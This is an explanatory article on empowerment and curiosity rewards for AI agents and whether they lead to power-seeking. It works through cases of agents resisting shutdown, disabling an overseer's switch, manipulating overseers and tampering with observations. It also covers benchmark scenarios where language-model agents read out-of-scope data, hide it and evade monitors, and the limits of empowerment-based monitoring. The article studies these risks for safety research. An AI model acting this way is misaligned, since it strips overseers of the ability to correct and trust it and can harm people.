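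The experiments covered four kinds of task and nine combinations of task and recorded data. The main comparison was with contrastive RL (CRL), which learns to reach goals by predicting which states follow from which actions. All the agents could also learn from the recorded data.

| Task | Result of adding the empowerment bonus to CRL |
|---|---|
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | Faster learning and higher success with both datasets |
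| Walking an ant through a maze | Faster learning and higher success with two of three datasets |
| Moving a point through a maze with teleporters | Faster learning and higher success with one of two datasets |
| Pushing a ball with an ant | About the same with both datasets |

The bonus also helped agents that already explored in another way. Adding it to CRL with an RND novelty bonus improved performance on the cube and both mazes. Adding it to SUPE, a method that learns skills from the recordings, sped up learning on the cube and the ant's maze. Garg and colleagues ran each agent five times and present the gains as learning curves. They claim that the empowerment bonus on its own improves on plain CRL, but not that it improves on RND.

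The football task is an exception because the estimates were highest around the ball, which the agent needed to move, but the bonus still made no difference. Knowing where it has control may not be enough for an agent when the hard part is learning to use that control.

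## Does maximising its own empowerment make an agent seek power?

Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns the reward an agent can expect before it knows its task. AI risk researchers define power in nearly the same way, as the ability to achieve many possible goals. An agent that maximises its own empowerment gains something close to this ability whatever its task turns out to be, so it seeks power by design. The harm this could do depends on how far ahead the agent looks, what it senses and what other rewards it has.

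### Two measures of control

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state as the average success of the best policy from that state over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, V*(s) is the highest expected return from s under that function, and E averages over the draws. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it can't change. The factor in front converts a total into a reward per step. Empowerment, by contrast, is the maximum of the mutual information I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | s) and does not involve rewards.

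Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to any of n states and stay there. It picks the state with the highest reward, which averages n/(n + 1). The agent can't leave a shutdown state, so n is 1 there and the state's POWER is 1/2.

| Lasting outcomes | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |
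| 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

The two measures rank states the same way when actions are reliable, outcomes last, and rewards are drawn independently from one distribution. They also can't contradict each other when one state offers every option that another does and more, because an extra option never lowers a maximum.

POWER and empowerment differ in how much they rise as options are added. Going from 8 outcomes to 16 raises POWER by 6% but empowerment by a third. POWER levels off here because no reward can exceed 1, whereas each doubling of the outcomes adds one bit of empowerment.

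The rankings can also reverse when actions are unreliable. In the earlier comparison, three outcomes that the agent reaches 80% of the time give less empowerment than two that it always reaches, but slightly more POWER (0.675 against 0.667). POWER also depends on which goals are possible. If no possible goal concerns the combination lock, the lock adds nothing to POWER, however much empowerment it provides.

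### Options as an end and as a means

The usual argument about power-seeking AI starts with an agent that wants something other than power. Money, computers and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals should all pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

Such an agent values options only for what it can do with them, and sometimes it does better with fewer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals. Similarly, if a long road leads to three shops and a short cut leads to two of them, most shoppers take the short cut because it probably leads to their favourite shop.

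An agent that maximises potential empowerment will always take a longer road if it keeps more options open, and has no reason to enter a shop if doing so would reduce them. Maximising empowerment also has no end point at which the agent would stop seeking power. By contrast, a robot that seeks power in order to deliver a parcel must eventually spend some of its time and energy on the delivery, and a designer can write the task so that it ends there.

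To argue that an agent with an unknown goal will seek power, someone has to show that certain goals lead to power-seeking and that the agent will have one of them. A critic can dispute either step. If an agent has been successfully trained to maximise empowerment, the first step is unnecessary because the reward already connects the agent's goal to power.

### The overseer and the off switch

Suppose an agent can reach eight distinct outcomes with certainty. Its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Now suppose an overseer switches the agent off with probability 1/2, whatever it does. The final state is then either "off" or the outcome the agent chose.

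If the agent chooses evenly among the eight outcomes, the entropy of the final state is 2.5 bits, of which 1 bit comes from whether the overseer intervened and 1.5 bits from the outcome when they did not. Knowing the agent's choice doesn't reveal whether the overseer intervened, so 1 bit of entropy remains and the agent's empowerment is the other 1.5 bits. In general, an overseer who intervenes with probability q reduces empowerment to (1 − q) × 3 bits.

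Preventing shutdown therefore doubles the agent's score. The agent would even give up most of its outcomes to remove the overseer, since three outcomes without interruption give 1.58 bits, more than it scores with the overseer present. The same calculation applies to effective empowerment, because an observer who finds the agent switched off can't tell which of eight skills it was using.

An agent with a randomly drawn goal sometimes has no reason to resist being switched off. If the rewards for the eight outcomes and the off state are drawn independently from the same distribution, the off state has the highest reward in one case in nine. Most goals still favour resistance, but a designer can look for one that doesn't. Under the empowerment objective, by contrast, an agent that is permanently off always scores zero.

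A designer can add a penalty for tampering with the switch, but it has to outweigh the empowerment the agent gains by tampering. Suppose shutdowns are temporary, so the agent faces the same prospect at every step, and the designer weights empowerment by β. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 1.5 bits per step is worth 150β in total, so a single penalty of 100β would not deter the agent. The agent also has to expect the penalty, and the penalty has to cover every way of preventing shutdown.

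Much of the loss comes from the overseer's unpredictability. If the overseer always switches the agent off when it attempts any of three particular outcomes out of the eight, and never otherwise, the agent can still produce the other five outcomes and "off". These six results give it 2.58 bits, so disabling the switch would add only 0.42 bits. Clear rules for intervention therefore weaken the agent's motive to resist but don't remove it. The agent could also regain control without touching the switch, by persuading the overseer to intervene only when the agent wanted.

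### Resources and other people

Resources raise empowerment when they let an agent produce more distinguishable results. If an agent can set ten independent two-way switches within its horizon, its empowerment is 10 bits. An eleventh switch would add one bit, as much as the first did, and the objective sets no level at which the agent has enough.

The number of action sequences available to an agent limits its empowerment, but the agent may be able to raise that limit. An agent with five actions and a horizon of five steps has 3,125 action sequences, so its empowerment can't exceed 11.6 bits. Once it can tell the results of all its sequences apart, acquiring another warehouse wouldn't increase its empowerment. A second robot arm would give it new actions, however, and a faster computer might let it fit more actions into the same time.

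Other people reduce an agent's empowerment when it can't predict what they will do. Suppose the agent controls a dial with eight positions, and half the time someone later turns the dial to a random position. The agent's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0.78. This is worse than being switched off half the time, because the final position doesn't reveal whether anyone interfered. Locking the person out would restore the 3 bits.

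But the person doesn't reduce the agent's empowerment if they always turn the dial two places to the right, since the agent can allow for that, or if they leave the dial alone whenever the agent asks. An empowerment-seeking agent thus has a motive to exclude people, predict them or gain influence over them, whichever is easiest. It may also just keep away from them, a response that Salge, Glackin and Polani examined in a 2013 paper about avoiding unpredictable agents. Likewise, the game companion ran from its own player until Guckelsberger and colleagues added a rule to stop it.

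One agent can gain power without others losing it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, so each has complete power over the order. Conflict begins when people want different things and won't give way. An overseer can't always defer to the agent as these friends do to each other, because overseeing it sometimes requires overruling it.

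### A derivation from universal AI

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that an ideal reward-seeking agent maximises empowerment even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. The paper starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. A later version, Self-AIXI, replaces the exhaustive search with predictions of the agent's own behaviour.

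Let π* be the optimal policy and ζ the agent's prediction of its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi derive

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ KL(π* ‖ ζ)

where the sum runs over the steps of an action sequence. As the agent learns, its self-prediction approaches the optimal policy and the divergence falls to zero. They conclude that the agent's variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and that power-seeking can therefore be an intrinsic drive as well as a means to reward.

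Several steps in the derivation depend on choices that AIXI doesn't require. Hayashi and Takahashi add a divergence term to the agent's objective with a weight λ, which is zero in the original Self-AIXI. An appendix calls λ positive in one place and negative in another. If λ is positive, their rule penalises the actions that the optimal policy favours more strongly than the agent's self-prediction does, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

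They also convert AIXI's choice into probabilities with a softmax, a formula that gives every action some chance of being chosen and better actions a higher chance. If two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, AIXI always takes the first, while the softmax takes it 52% of the time. The randomness matters because an agent whose action never varies has no effective empowerment.

The most doubtful step is the guess about past actions. Empowerment compares the probability of an action before its result is known with its probability afterwards. Hayashi and Takahashi use the policy's probabilities for the latter, but a policy gives the probability of an action *before* the result. For a single action, the two probabilities are then identical, so the calculated mutual information is zero in every environment. Over several steps, it measures how much the agent's actions respond to its observations, as with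 the robot that copied playing cards without influencing them.

Even if we accept the formula, a divergence of zero only means that variational empowerment equals true empowerment, and both can be low in the state the agent has reached. In the five-cell column, an agent rewarded for entering cell 5 can learn to predict itself perfectly and still finish where its empowerment is zero.

If two regions offer the same reward, an agent with an added empowerment bonus will prefer the one where it has more control. This preference comes from the bonus, so it doesn't show that every very capable reward-seeking agent has the same drive. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as mainly conceptual and report no experiments.

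### Why the agents so far have been harmless

The agents that built bridges and balanced poles looked between 3 and 15 steps ahead. Shutdown affects such an agent's score only if it could happen within those steps, and a hundred-step plan to gain control has no value to the agent until the benefit is that close. Short horizons therefore give some protection against power-seeking, but they also remove much of what makes empowerment useful. Even a short horizon can cover a lot if each step is large. For an agent that works with a computer, one action might be a whole program.

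Limited sensors also help curb power-seeking. An agent that senses only its own position gains no empowerment from a bank account unless the money helps it reach more places. But it also has no reason to avoid damaging things it can't sense, so such a robot would dig through a flower bed as readily as through bare earth.

Many empowerment-seeking agents settle in one place, but this doesn't show that they wouldn't seek power. Some settled where they did only because they had poor world models, and an agent that has settled may still defend its position. Even an agent that otherwise never moves has the same reason as any other to avoid being switched off.

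### Objections to power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues support instrumental convergence with theorems about optimal policies. If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, with the states relabelled, then the first state has at least as much POWER for most ways of assigning rewards to states. Under further conditions, going to the first state is also optimal at least as often as going to the second. A shutdown state offers only one future, so avoiding shutdown is better under most reward functions.

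Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these theorems fall well short of predicting a catastrophe, because showing that power is useful doesn't show that an agent would disempower humanity to get it. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

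Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting reward functions. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would favour something else. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he adds that designers choose rewards with some care, so we can't predict what they will build from a result that ignores their choices.

These objections are strong against inferring catastrophe from unknown goals, but weaker for an agent that maximises only its own empowerment. It has no other values to hold it back, and its goal is known without counting reward functions. Thorstad's point about designers does apply, since they can decide not to use this reward. He also observes that language models understand moral reasons well enough to refuse an absurd plan, such as giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but an agent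 can understand why people object to its plan even if its reward gives their objection no weight.

One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can move about freely but never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents should choose to go there. If they would, adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. If they would instead recognise that all its states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

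Dreamland might work as a fix for an empowerment-seeking agent. It is a larger version of the combination lock, and the agent would enter if it could distinguish more states there within its horizon. Thorstad assumes that nothing in Dreamland affects the outside world, but a real machine would still need electricity and have an off switch, so a far-sighted agent would have reason to secure both before entering.

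Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that agents may tend to preserve their options but argues that disempowering humans could remove some of these options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This is also plausible for an agent that maximises empowerment, since it can influence people who respond to it. That influence gives the agent a reason to keep people around, but not a reason to leave them free to refuse it.

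Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He treats power as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. Staying alive usually leaves more open than dying, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the same result as a dead one. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer.

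In his proof, an agent chooses between two ways of influencing which of eight outcomes occurs. It can rule one out and leave the rest equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An easily pleased agent likes every outcome except one, while a demanding agent likes only one.

| Kind of influence | Success if easily pleased | Success if demanding | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
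| Rule out one outcome | 100% | 14% | 0.19 bits |
| Favour one outcome | 90% | 30% | 0.15 bits |

An agent with an unknown goal might or might not seek power, but one that maximises its own empowerment always will. This makes its behaviour easier to predict and its power-seeking harder to avoid.

Tarsney thinks the incomplete ranking matters less for agents that have a good chance of nearly absolute power. Most goals would favour such power unless gaining it required a large sacrifice or the alternative was already very good. In a world with many strong competitors, he expects instrumental convergence to predict much less. Those competitors would also block an empowerment-seeking agent's plans, but the agent would still be motivated to increase its empowerment.

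### The safer tunnel

Wanting to keep one's options open can also make an agent careful. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, tested this with a simulated ball in a square box, where a wall with two tunnels separated the ball from its goal. The tunnel in the middle was shorter but narrow, and the one on the right was wider. The ball received

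r = 1 for reaching the goal + β · empowerment

with empowerment measured over five steps from camera images. Empowerment was low in the narrow tunnel, because the ball often hit the walls and couldn't get out within five steps. As the researchers raised β, the ball came to prefer the longer route through the wide tunnel.

Zhao and colleagues call a state intrinsically safe if the agent has many futures to choose from, because it can then act to prevent a bad one. The idea is sensible, and it fits the block-world agents that avoided lava without being penalised for touching it. But collisions in the narrow tunnel only slowed the ball and could not damage it, so the experiment shows a preference for room to move and gives no accident rates.

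The bonus may also have favoured the longer route because the ball received it at every step until it reached the goal, which ended the episode. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.95, a constant bonus of b per step adds up to 20b for a ball that never reaches the goal, compared with 1 for reaching it at once. A ball that received more than 0.05 per step would do better to stay in the open. A fairer test would add real hazards and compare routes of equal length.

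An agent that protects itself also protects others when the same accident would hurt both. A delivery robot that avoids tight spaces is less likely to fall downstairs and land on someone. But an agent can also protect itself in ways that harm other people. The robot could keep its options open by waiting for a crowd to pass or by pushing through before the crowd arrives, and empowerment alone gives it no reason to avoid pushing people. The off switch is the extreme case of this conflict, because it protects people by removing the machine's options.

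### Empowerment as a warning sign

If gaining power raises empowerment, people could measure an AI system's empowerment without rewarding the system for it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do this for agents that use a language model to play text games, browse websites and operate software. Their method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment from records of what the agent observed and did:

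1. A language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers.
2. One network scores how well a later observation fits the current observation and the action. It trains by picking the real later observation from among others taken from different runs.
3. Another network does the same without knowing the action.
4. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate of empowerment.

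The subtraction removes what can be predicted about the future from the current situation alone, so an agent locked in a cupboard should score close to zero. In small text games where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with them. The method stayed accurate when they varied the wording of the observations.

Their test closest to a safety problem used a shop's administration website. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its task. An agent based on GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Although the estimator was given no information about the importance of passwords, its average empowerment estimate was 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones.

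This is promising but far from a working alarm. The true quantity can't be negative, so the negative estimates show that the errors are about as large as the changes an alarm would have to detect. For usernames alone, the difference between valid and invalid entries was not statistically significant. Song and colleagues compared averages but did not set an alarm threshold or report a false-alarm rate. Logging in was also part of the assigned task, so the test shows that EELMA can detect a gain in access, but not that it can tell an authorised gain from an unauthorised one.

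Two of EELMA's failures as a measure of ability bear on whether it could detect agents that go where they shouldn't. On a copy of Reddit built for testing, an agent based on the model Qwen had high empowerment although it did badly at its tasks, because it left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. Song and colleagues regard this score as inflated, but it is the right result for someone watching for such behaviour. In a customer-service test, however, small models scored highly because they invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, so an alarm based on EELMA would have gone off for the least capable agents.

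The method also misses the kinds of power that matter most in the shutdown example. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it could overlook an agent that talked its overseer out of intervening. And because it measures effective empowerment, an agent that quietly obtained a password would show little control until it used the password. A warning measure would have to estimate potential empowerment, which is much harder. For now, EELMA is better suited to flagging moments in a long record for a person to check than to certifying that an agent has gained no power.

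## Is a curious or novelty-seeking agent safer?

A curious or novelty-seeking agent gets no reward for control itself, so it has a less direct reason to gain power than an agent that maximises its own empowerment. It can still be dangerous, because it may do harm while trying things out, lose interest in people, or take resources to learn more.

Suppose a household robot that has never seen a broken vase finds a shelf of vases. If it has a novelty bonus, it gains by knocking one off. If it counts exact images, every pile of fragments is new, so it has a reason to continue. A robot rewarded for prediction error also continues, because it can't predict where each fragment will land. A robot rewarded for information gain learns a lot from the first vase and almost nothing from the tenth. It breaks the fewest vases, but breaking even one is unacceptable if that vase is irreplaceable.

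| Danger | Novelty | Prediction error | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm while exploring | High until the agent has seen the harmful results | Lasts while the results stay unpredictable | High at first, then falls |
| Indifference to people | Grows as people become familiar | Any source of noise can be more rewarding than people | Grows as the agent comes to understand people |
| Taking resources | To reach unseen states | Weak, because a random screen is enough | Strong while expensive questions remain open |

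A curious agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely theories of the world has 10 bits to learn. If simple experiments provide six bits, the other four may require a telescope or a laboratory, and the reward doesn't limit the resources the agent may use to get them. Thorstad's warning against inferring catastrophe from the usefulness of power also applies here, but an agent with no other reward has no reason to limit itself to the resources people are willing to give it.

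### Why thorough exploration is fatal

The information-gain agent in the lava grid died often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that any agent that explores enough to guarantee good performance in every environment will eventually be killed or incapacitated. Their agents explore to earn a task reward between 0 and 1, so the theorem is about exploration in general, whatever motivates it.

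An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from its current situation, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Even an agent trapped in a pit meets this standard, because nothing it could do there would be any better.

The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything:

1. Suppose the agent presses a red button five times, gains nothing and never presses it again.
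2. A program could generate a world that matches the real one until the sixth press, after which every reward is 1 forever. The agent's experience fits both worlds.
3. In the second world, an agent that never presses the button again misses the maximum reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
4. The agent must therefore press a sixth time and, by the same argument, a seventh, and so on without end.
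5. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 presses is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most 0.004%.

The same argument applies to any plan of fixed length that a program could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They point out that even a pen gives a person that ability.

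The proof assumes that no agent in the real world can earn nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found a way to do so could stop exploring. The existing asymptotically optimal agents keep trying everything whether or not this assumption holds. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information gain. They explore less and less often as they learn, but never stop completely.

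The theorem also applies to harm to people, because it covers any event that the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards would reveal. So the agent will either eventually injure someone seriously or lose every recurring opportunity to do so. The second outcome could be harmless, for example if people keep the agent behind a locked door.

The conclusion does not apply in an ergodic world, where an agent can get from any state to any other and every mistake is reversible. Much research on reinforcement learning assumes such a world. The theorem also gives no time frame for the disaster, so an agent that runs for a week may be in little danger.

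This result doesn't cover agents that stop exploring when the expected benefit no longer outweighs the reward they expect to lose. AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-seeking agent, is one of these. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected reward per step from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a try at step 100 still gives 0, another would lower the expected reward to at most 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying, even though the action might have started giving 1 at the next step.

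A cautious agent of this kind isn't necessarily safe. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asks why designers shouldn't simply use such agents. The reply is that their initial beliefs entirely determine how much they explore, and almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of beliefs.

The advice in that discussion is to leave exploration to a person or another trusted entity. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that does this by being more likely to let a mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot from exploring. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but Mentee is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

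### Agents that seek only knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposes an agent that has no task reward and needs no teacher. Its only goal is to explore its world completely.

The agent considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives each one an initial weight. Each observation rules out the programs that would have produced something else. The agent's utility is

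u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that fit its history h, and the agent tries to make this total as small as possible by some point in the future. If eight programs are equally likely, an action that gives the same result under all of them is worthless. An action that gives one result under four of them and a different result under the other four halves the remaining weight.

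This version has the noisy-TV problem, because every image of static rules out all the programs that would have produced a different one. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says that the agent works only in deterministic worlds. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls this agent entropy-seeking and contrasts it with an information-seeking agent, which maximises expected information gain.

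*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking version and showed that it doesn't treat noise as information. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would have little left to learn. This is an advantage over an agent that seeks only to predict correctly, which might have no reason to avoid a trap where nothing ever changes. But an information-seeking agent can avoid only the traps it has some reason to expect, and it could still be dangerous to people, because an experiment that kills a bystander may leave the agent able to keep learning.

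### The delusion box

A capable agent might find a way to alter its own observations, for example by putting a picture in front of its camera. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, represent this with a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the rest of the world. The agent can program the box to replace whatever it would have observed. They compare four ideal agents that have access to one:

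| What the agent seeks | How it uses the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Sets the reward signal to its maximum |
| A goal defined by observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Produces a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge | Doesn't use it for long |

Suppose the knowledge-seeking agent considers 16 equally likely worlds, eight of which contain a delusion box. Trying to use the box once tells the agent whether it exists, which leaves eight worlds and provides 1 bit of information. After that, the agent can predict any picture it programs the box to show, so seeing the picture doesn't rule out any of the eight. Observing the real world can narrow them to one, which provides another 3 bits.

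Ring and Orseau argue for these results without formally proving them, and their agents have unlimited computing power. The reasoning is convincing for ideal information gain, but other forms of curiosity don't have the same protection. A box that showed a different picture at every step would satisfy an agent that counts exact images. An agent rewarded for prediction error could program the box to show a pattern too complicated for its own world model to predict.

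Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it would behave as designed. But an agent that behaves as designed can still harm people. If nobody knows the lethal dose of a drug, the agent could learn it by giving the drug to people, but not by inventing a result. Its reward depends on what it learns, so the deaths wouldn't reduce it. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box might leave most of the world alone, provided nobody threatened it or the box, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent has to keep experimenting on the real world.

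A curious agent also has a reason to protect itself. When Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite an agent's code, the reward-seeking agent behaved just like one whose only goal was survival. The knowledge-seeking agent had a goal beyond survival, since staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything. But it still tried to prevent changes that would stop it from learning, so it has a motive to resist shutdown, as the empowerment-seeking agent does.

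### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk has argued that a maximally curious AI would preserve humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. Nate Soares of MIRI replies that keeping people around isn't the most effective or efficient way to satisfy curiosity. An AI might learn more by using the same land and energy for something else. It might also keep a few people to study and have no use for the rest.

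The reply is strongest against agents rewarded for prediction error, since a screen of random noise would keep such an agent occupied with nobody else present. It also applies to agents rewarded for novelty or information gain, because people can be interesting without being well. An AI could learn more from a city during an epidemic than from a healthy city it already understands.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential for making a capable AI but harmful to alignment, meaning whether the AI is trying to do what people want. An AI might satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value. Byrnes imagines one torn between rescuing him from a burning house and finding out how people behave when they are on fire.

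Byrnes also thinks designers might be able to turn off the curiosity drive once an AI is intelligent enough, without making it less capable. The AI could then seek information because it helps with other goals, as people do when they read a boring book for the information in it. A critic objected that an AI without curiosity might miss facts that should change its plans. Byrnes answered that a chess program doesn't need a separate desire to keep its queen, because it can learn that losing the queen usually loses the game. Soares similarly argues that an AI has to investigate surprises to achieve difficult goals, but doesn't have to value curiosity for its own sake. An AI that seems fascinated by people may therefore lose interest once it has the information it needs.

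Musk's claim is more plausible for an agent that seeks information gain over a very long horizon. Such an agent can't know in advance what will be worth studying, and killing everyone would destroy information it couldn't get anywhere else. People also keep producing new things to learn about. Under the delusion-box argument, the agent couldn't replace them with a simulation it had made up, at least until it understood them well enough to make the simulation accurate.

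How well this defence works depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose people provide one unit of information a year for as long as they exist, and their resources, if the agent took them, would provide three units a year for ten years and then nothing. An agent that looks ten years ahead would take the resources, gaining 30 units instead of 10, but one that looks 100 years ahead would leave people alone, gaining 100 units instead of 30. If the resources kept providing three units a year for as long as people would have existed, both agents would take them.

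Even with favourable numbers, the agent only has a reason to keep people at the population size and in the conditions that let it learn the most. The defence gives some reason to doubt that a curious AI would cause human extinction, but none to expect that it would leave people free or unharmed.

### When the bonus fades

Most curiosity bonuses shrink as an agent learns, which might make a curious agent safer over time, but the total number of risky experiments depends on how quickly it loses interest. If the probability of a risky experiment on day t is 1/t, the agent performs on average about 7 in the first 1,000 days and 14 in the first million, and the expected total grows without limit even though the daily probability approaches zero. If the probability is 1/t², the expected total never exceeds 1.65.

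The bonus can also return. A robot that has explored a laboratory thoroughly may find its first real house full of new things, so if it is still learning, it could be most curious on the day people start to use it. The robot can also make a familiar place new by rearranging or breaking things.

A designer can prevent this by freezing the policy at the end of training, so that the agent no longer learns from the bonus. The policy may still contain habits from an earlier stage, such as opening every closed door. If training continues until the bonus disappears, these habits may disappear too, but nothing will guide the agent's behaviour. In simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, the information-gain agent acted at random once it knew its environment, which would be dangerous in a powerful robot.

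It is better to use curiosity as a temporary addition to a task reward, reduce it to zero before training ends, and then check what the agent still does. Reducing it to zero removes the agent's reason to seek information for its own sake. Its safety then depends mainly on the task reward.

### Testing language models for curiosity

A system can look for information beyond its task even if its designers never gave it a curiosity bonus. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, look for this in 13 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They define curiosity as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope, and treat it as one of five "misaligned motives". Power-seeking is another. They use two tests for each:

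| Motive | Items | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 200 ambiguous requests | Asking the user a clarifying question |
| Curiosity | 150 multiple-choice questions | Exploring something unknown despite a safety-related cost |
| Power-seeking | 1,000 multiple-choice questions | Choosing power when there is no obvious task |
| Power-seeking | 400 planning exercises | Plans that gather resources or strengthen the AI, especially early and without pressure |

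Each motive's score is the average of its two tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Curiosity generally scored lower than the other motives. Power-seeking scored in the middle and varied considerably between models. Sycophancy (seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways) and favouring AI over people scored highest, with many models at around 0.5 or more on these two. In one model, Qwen3.5-27B, curiosity and power-seeking both scored below 0.3, the threshold Huang and colleagues used to choose which motives to train against.

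The low curiosity scores are only mildly reassuring, because the first test rewards behavior that doesn't fit the definition. A model that asks which of two files a user wants deleted is seeking information, but it is staying within its task and avoiding a mistake. A model that always asks for clarification and never chooses to explore despite a downside would score 0.5. A model that never asks but chooses to explore despite a downside half the time would score only 0.25, even though it is more worrying.

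The other three tests are closer to their definitions, but they also consist of questions and answers. A model that chooses to open a forbidden file in a multiple-choice question may be following a pattern from its training data, and might not open a real one. A model that gives the safe answer may have recognised that it was being tested. The researchers separately tested whether models can recognise their situation, including the presence of monitoring, and the average score was 0.71.

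Huang and colleagues also ran simulations in which models could use tools. In one, an agent has to summarise datasets from a list of approved web pages but comes across a link to private data. The agent fails if it reads the data, leaves this out of its report and escapes detection by a monitoring program. This behaviour is much closer to out-of-scope curiosity than asking a clarifying question is.

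That simulation is one of a group of five, three involving curiosity and two involving power-seeking. The researchers predicted failures from a score that multiplies the relevant motive by the model's dangerous abilities and its skill at evading monitors. Within the group, the correlation between this score and the failure rate was 0.51, so the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The correlation doesn't measure how much curiosity contributed, because a model could fail more often just by being more capable or better at hiding what it did.

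The instructions can also produce the behaviour directly. In another of the simulations, the agent is instructed to keep a secret copy of a malicious program, so an agent that does so may simply be following instructions.

A better test for a curiosity drive would give an agent access to private files without encouraging it to read them, and vary how much it could learn from them. A curious agent should open unfamiliar files more often than copies of files it has already read, even when neither would help with its task. If it opened both equally often, curiosity would be a poor explanation for why it opened them.

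## Would it be safer to reward an AI for empowering people?

An empowerment-seeking agent resists being switched off because its reward measures its own control. A human empowerment objective instead rewards an AI for increasing people's control, measured with the same formula. The AI doesn't have to know what the person wants, since more options help with most goals.

### A substitute for Asimov's laws

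*The Three Laws of Neurorobotics* recounts that Isaac Asimov introduced his three laws of robotics in a 1942 story. Under these laws, a robot may not injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. *Machine Ethics* points out that anyone trying to build these laws into a real machine would struggle with the first law's idea of harm.

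In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed replacing Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics with three kinds of empowerment. The human's empowerment replaces the law against harming humans, since injury, imprisonment and death all reduce a person's empowerment. The human's influence on the robot replaces the law of obedience, and the robot's own empowerment replaces the law of self-preservation.

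Asimov ranked his laws, but a robot that adds up three quantities can trade one for another. In the earlier example, an overseer who switched a robot off half the time reduced its empowerment by 1.5 bits. A working off switch gives the overseer one bit of influence on the robot. If both quantities have the same weight, disabling the switch raises the robot's total by half a bit, leaving aside any change in the overseer's own empowerment. To prevent this, the overseer's influence would need more than 1.5 times the weight of the robot's empowerment.

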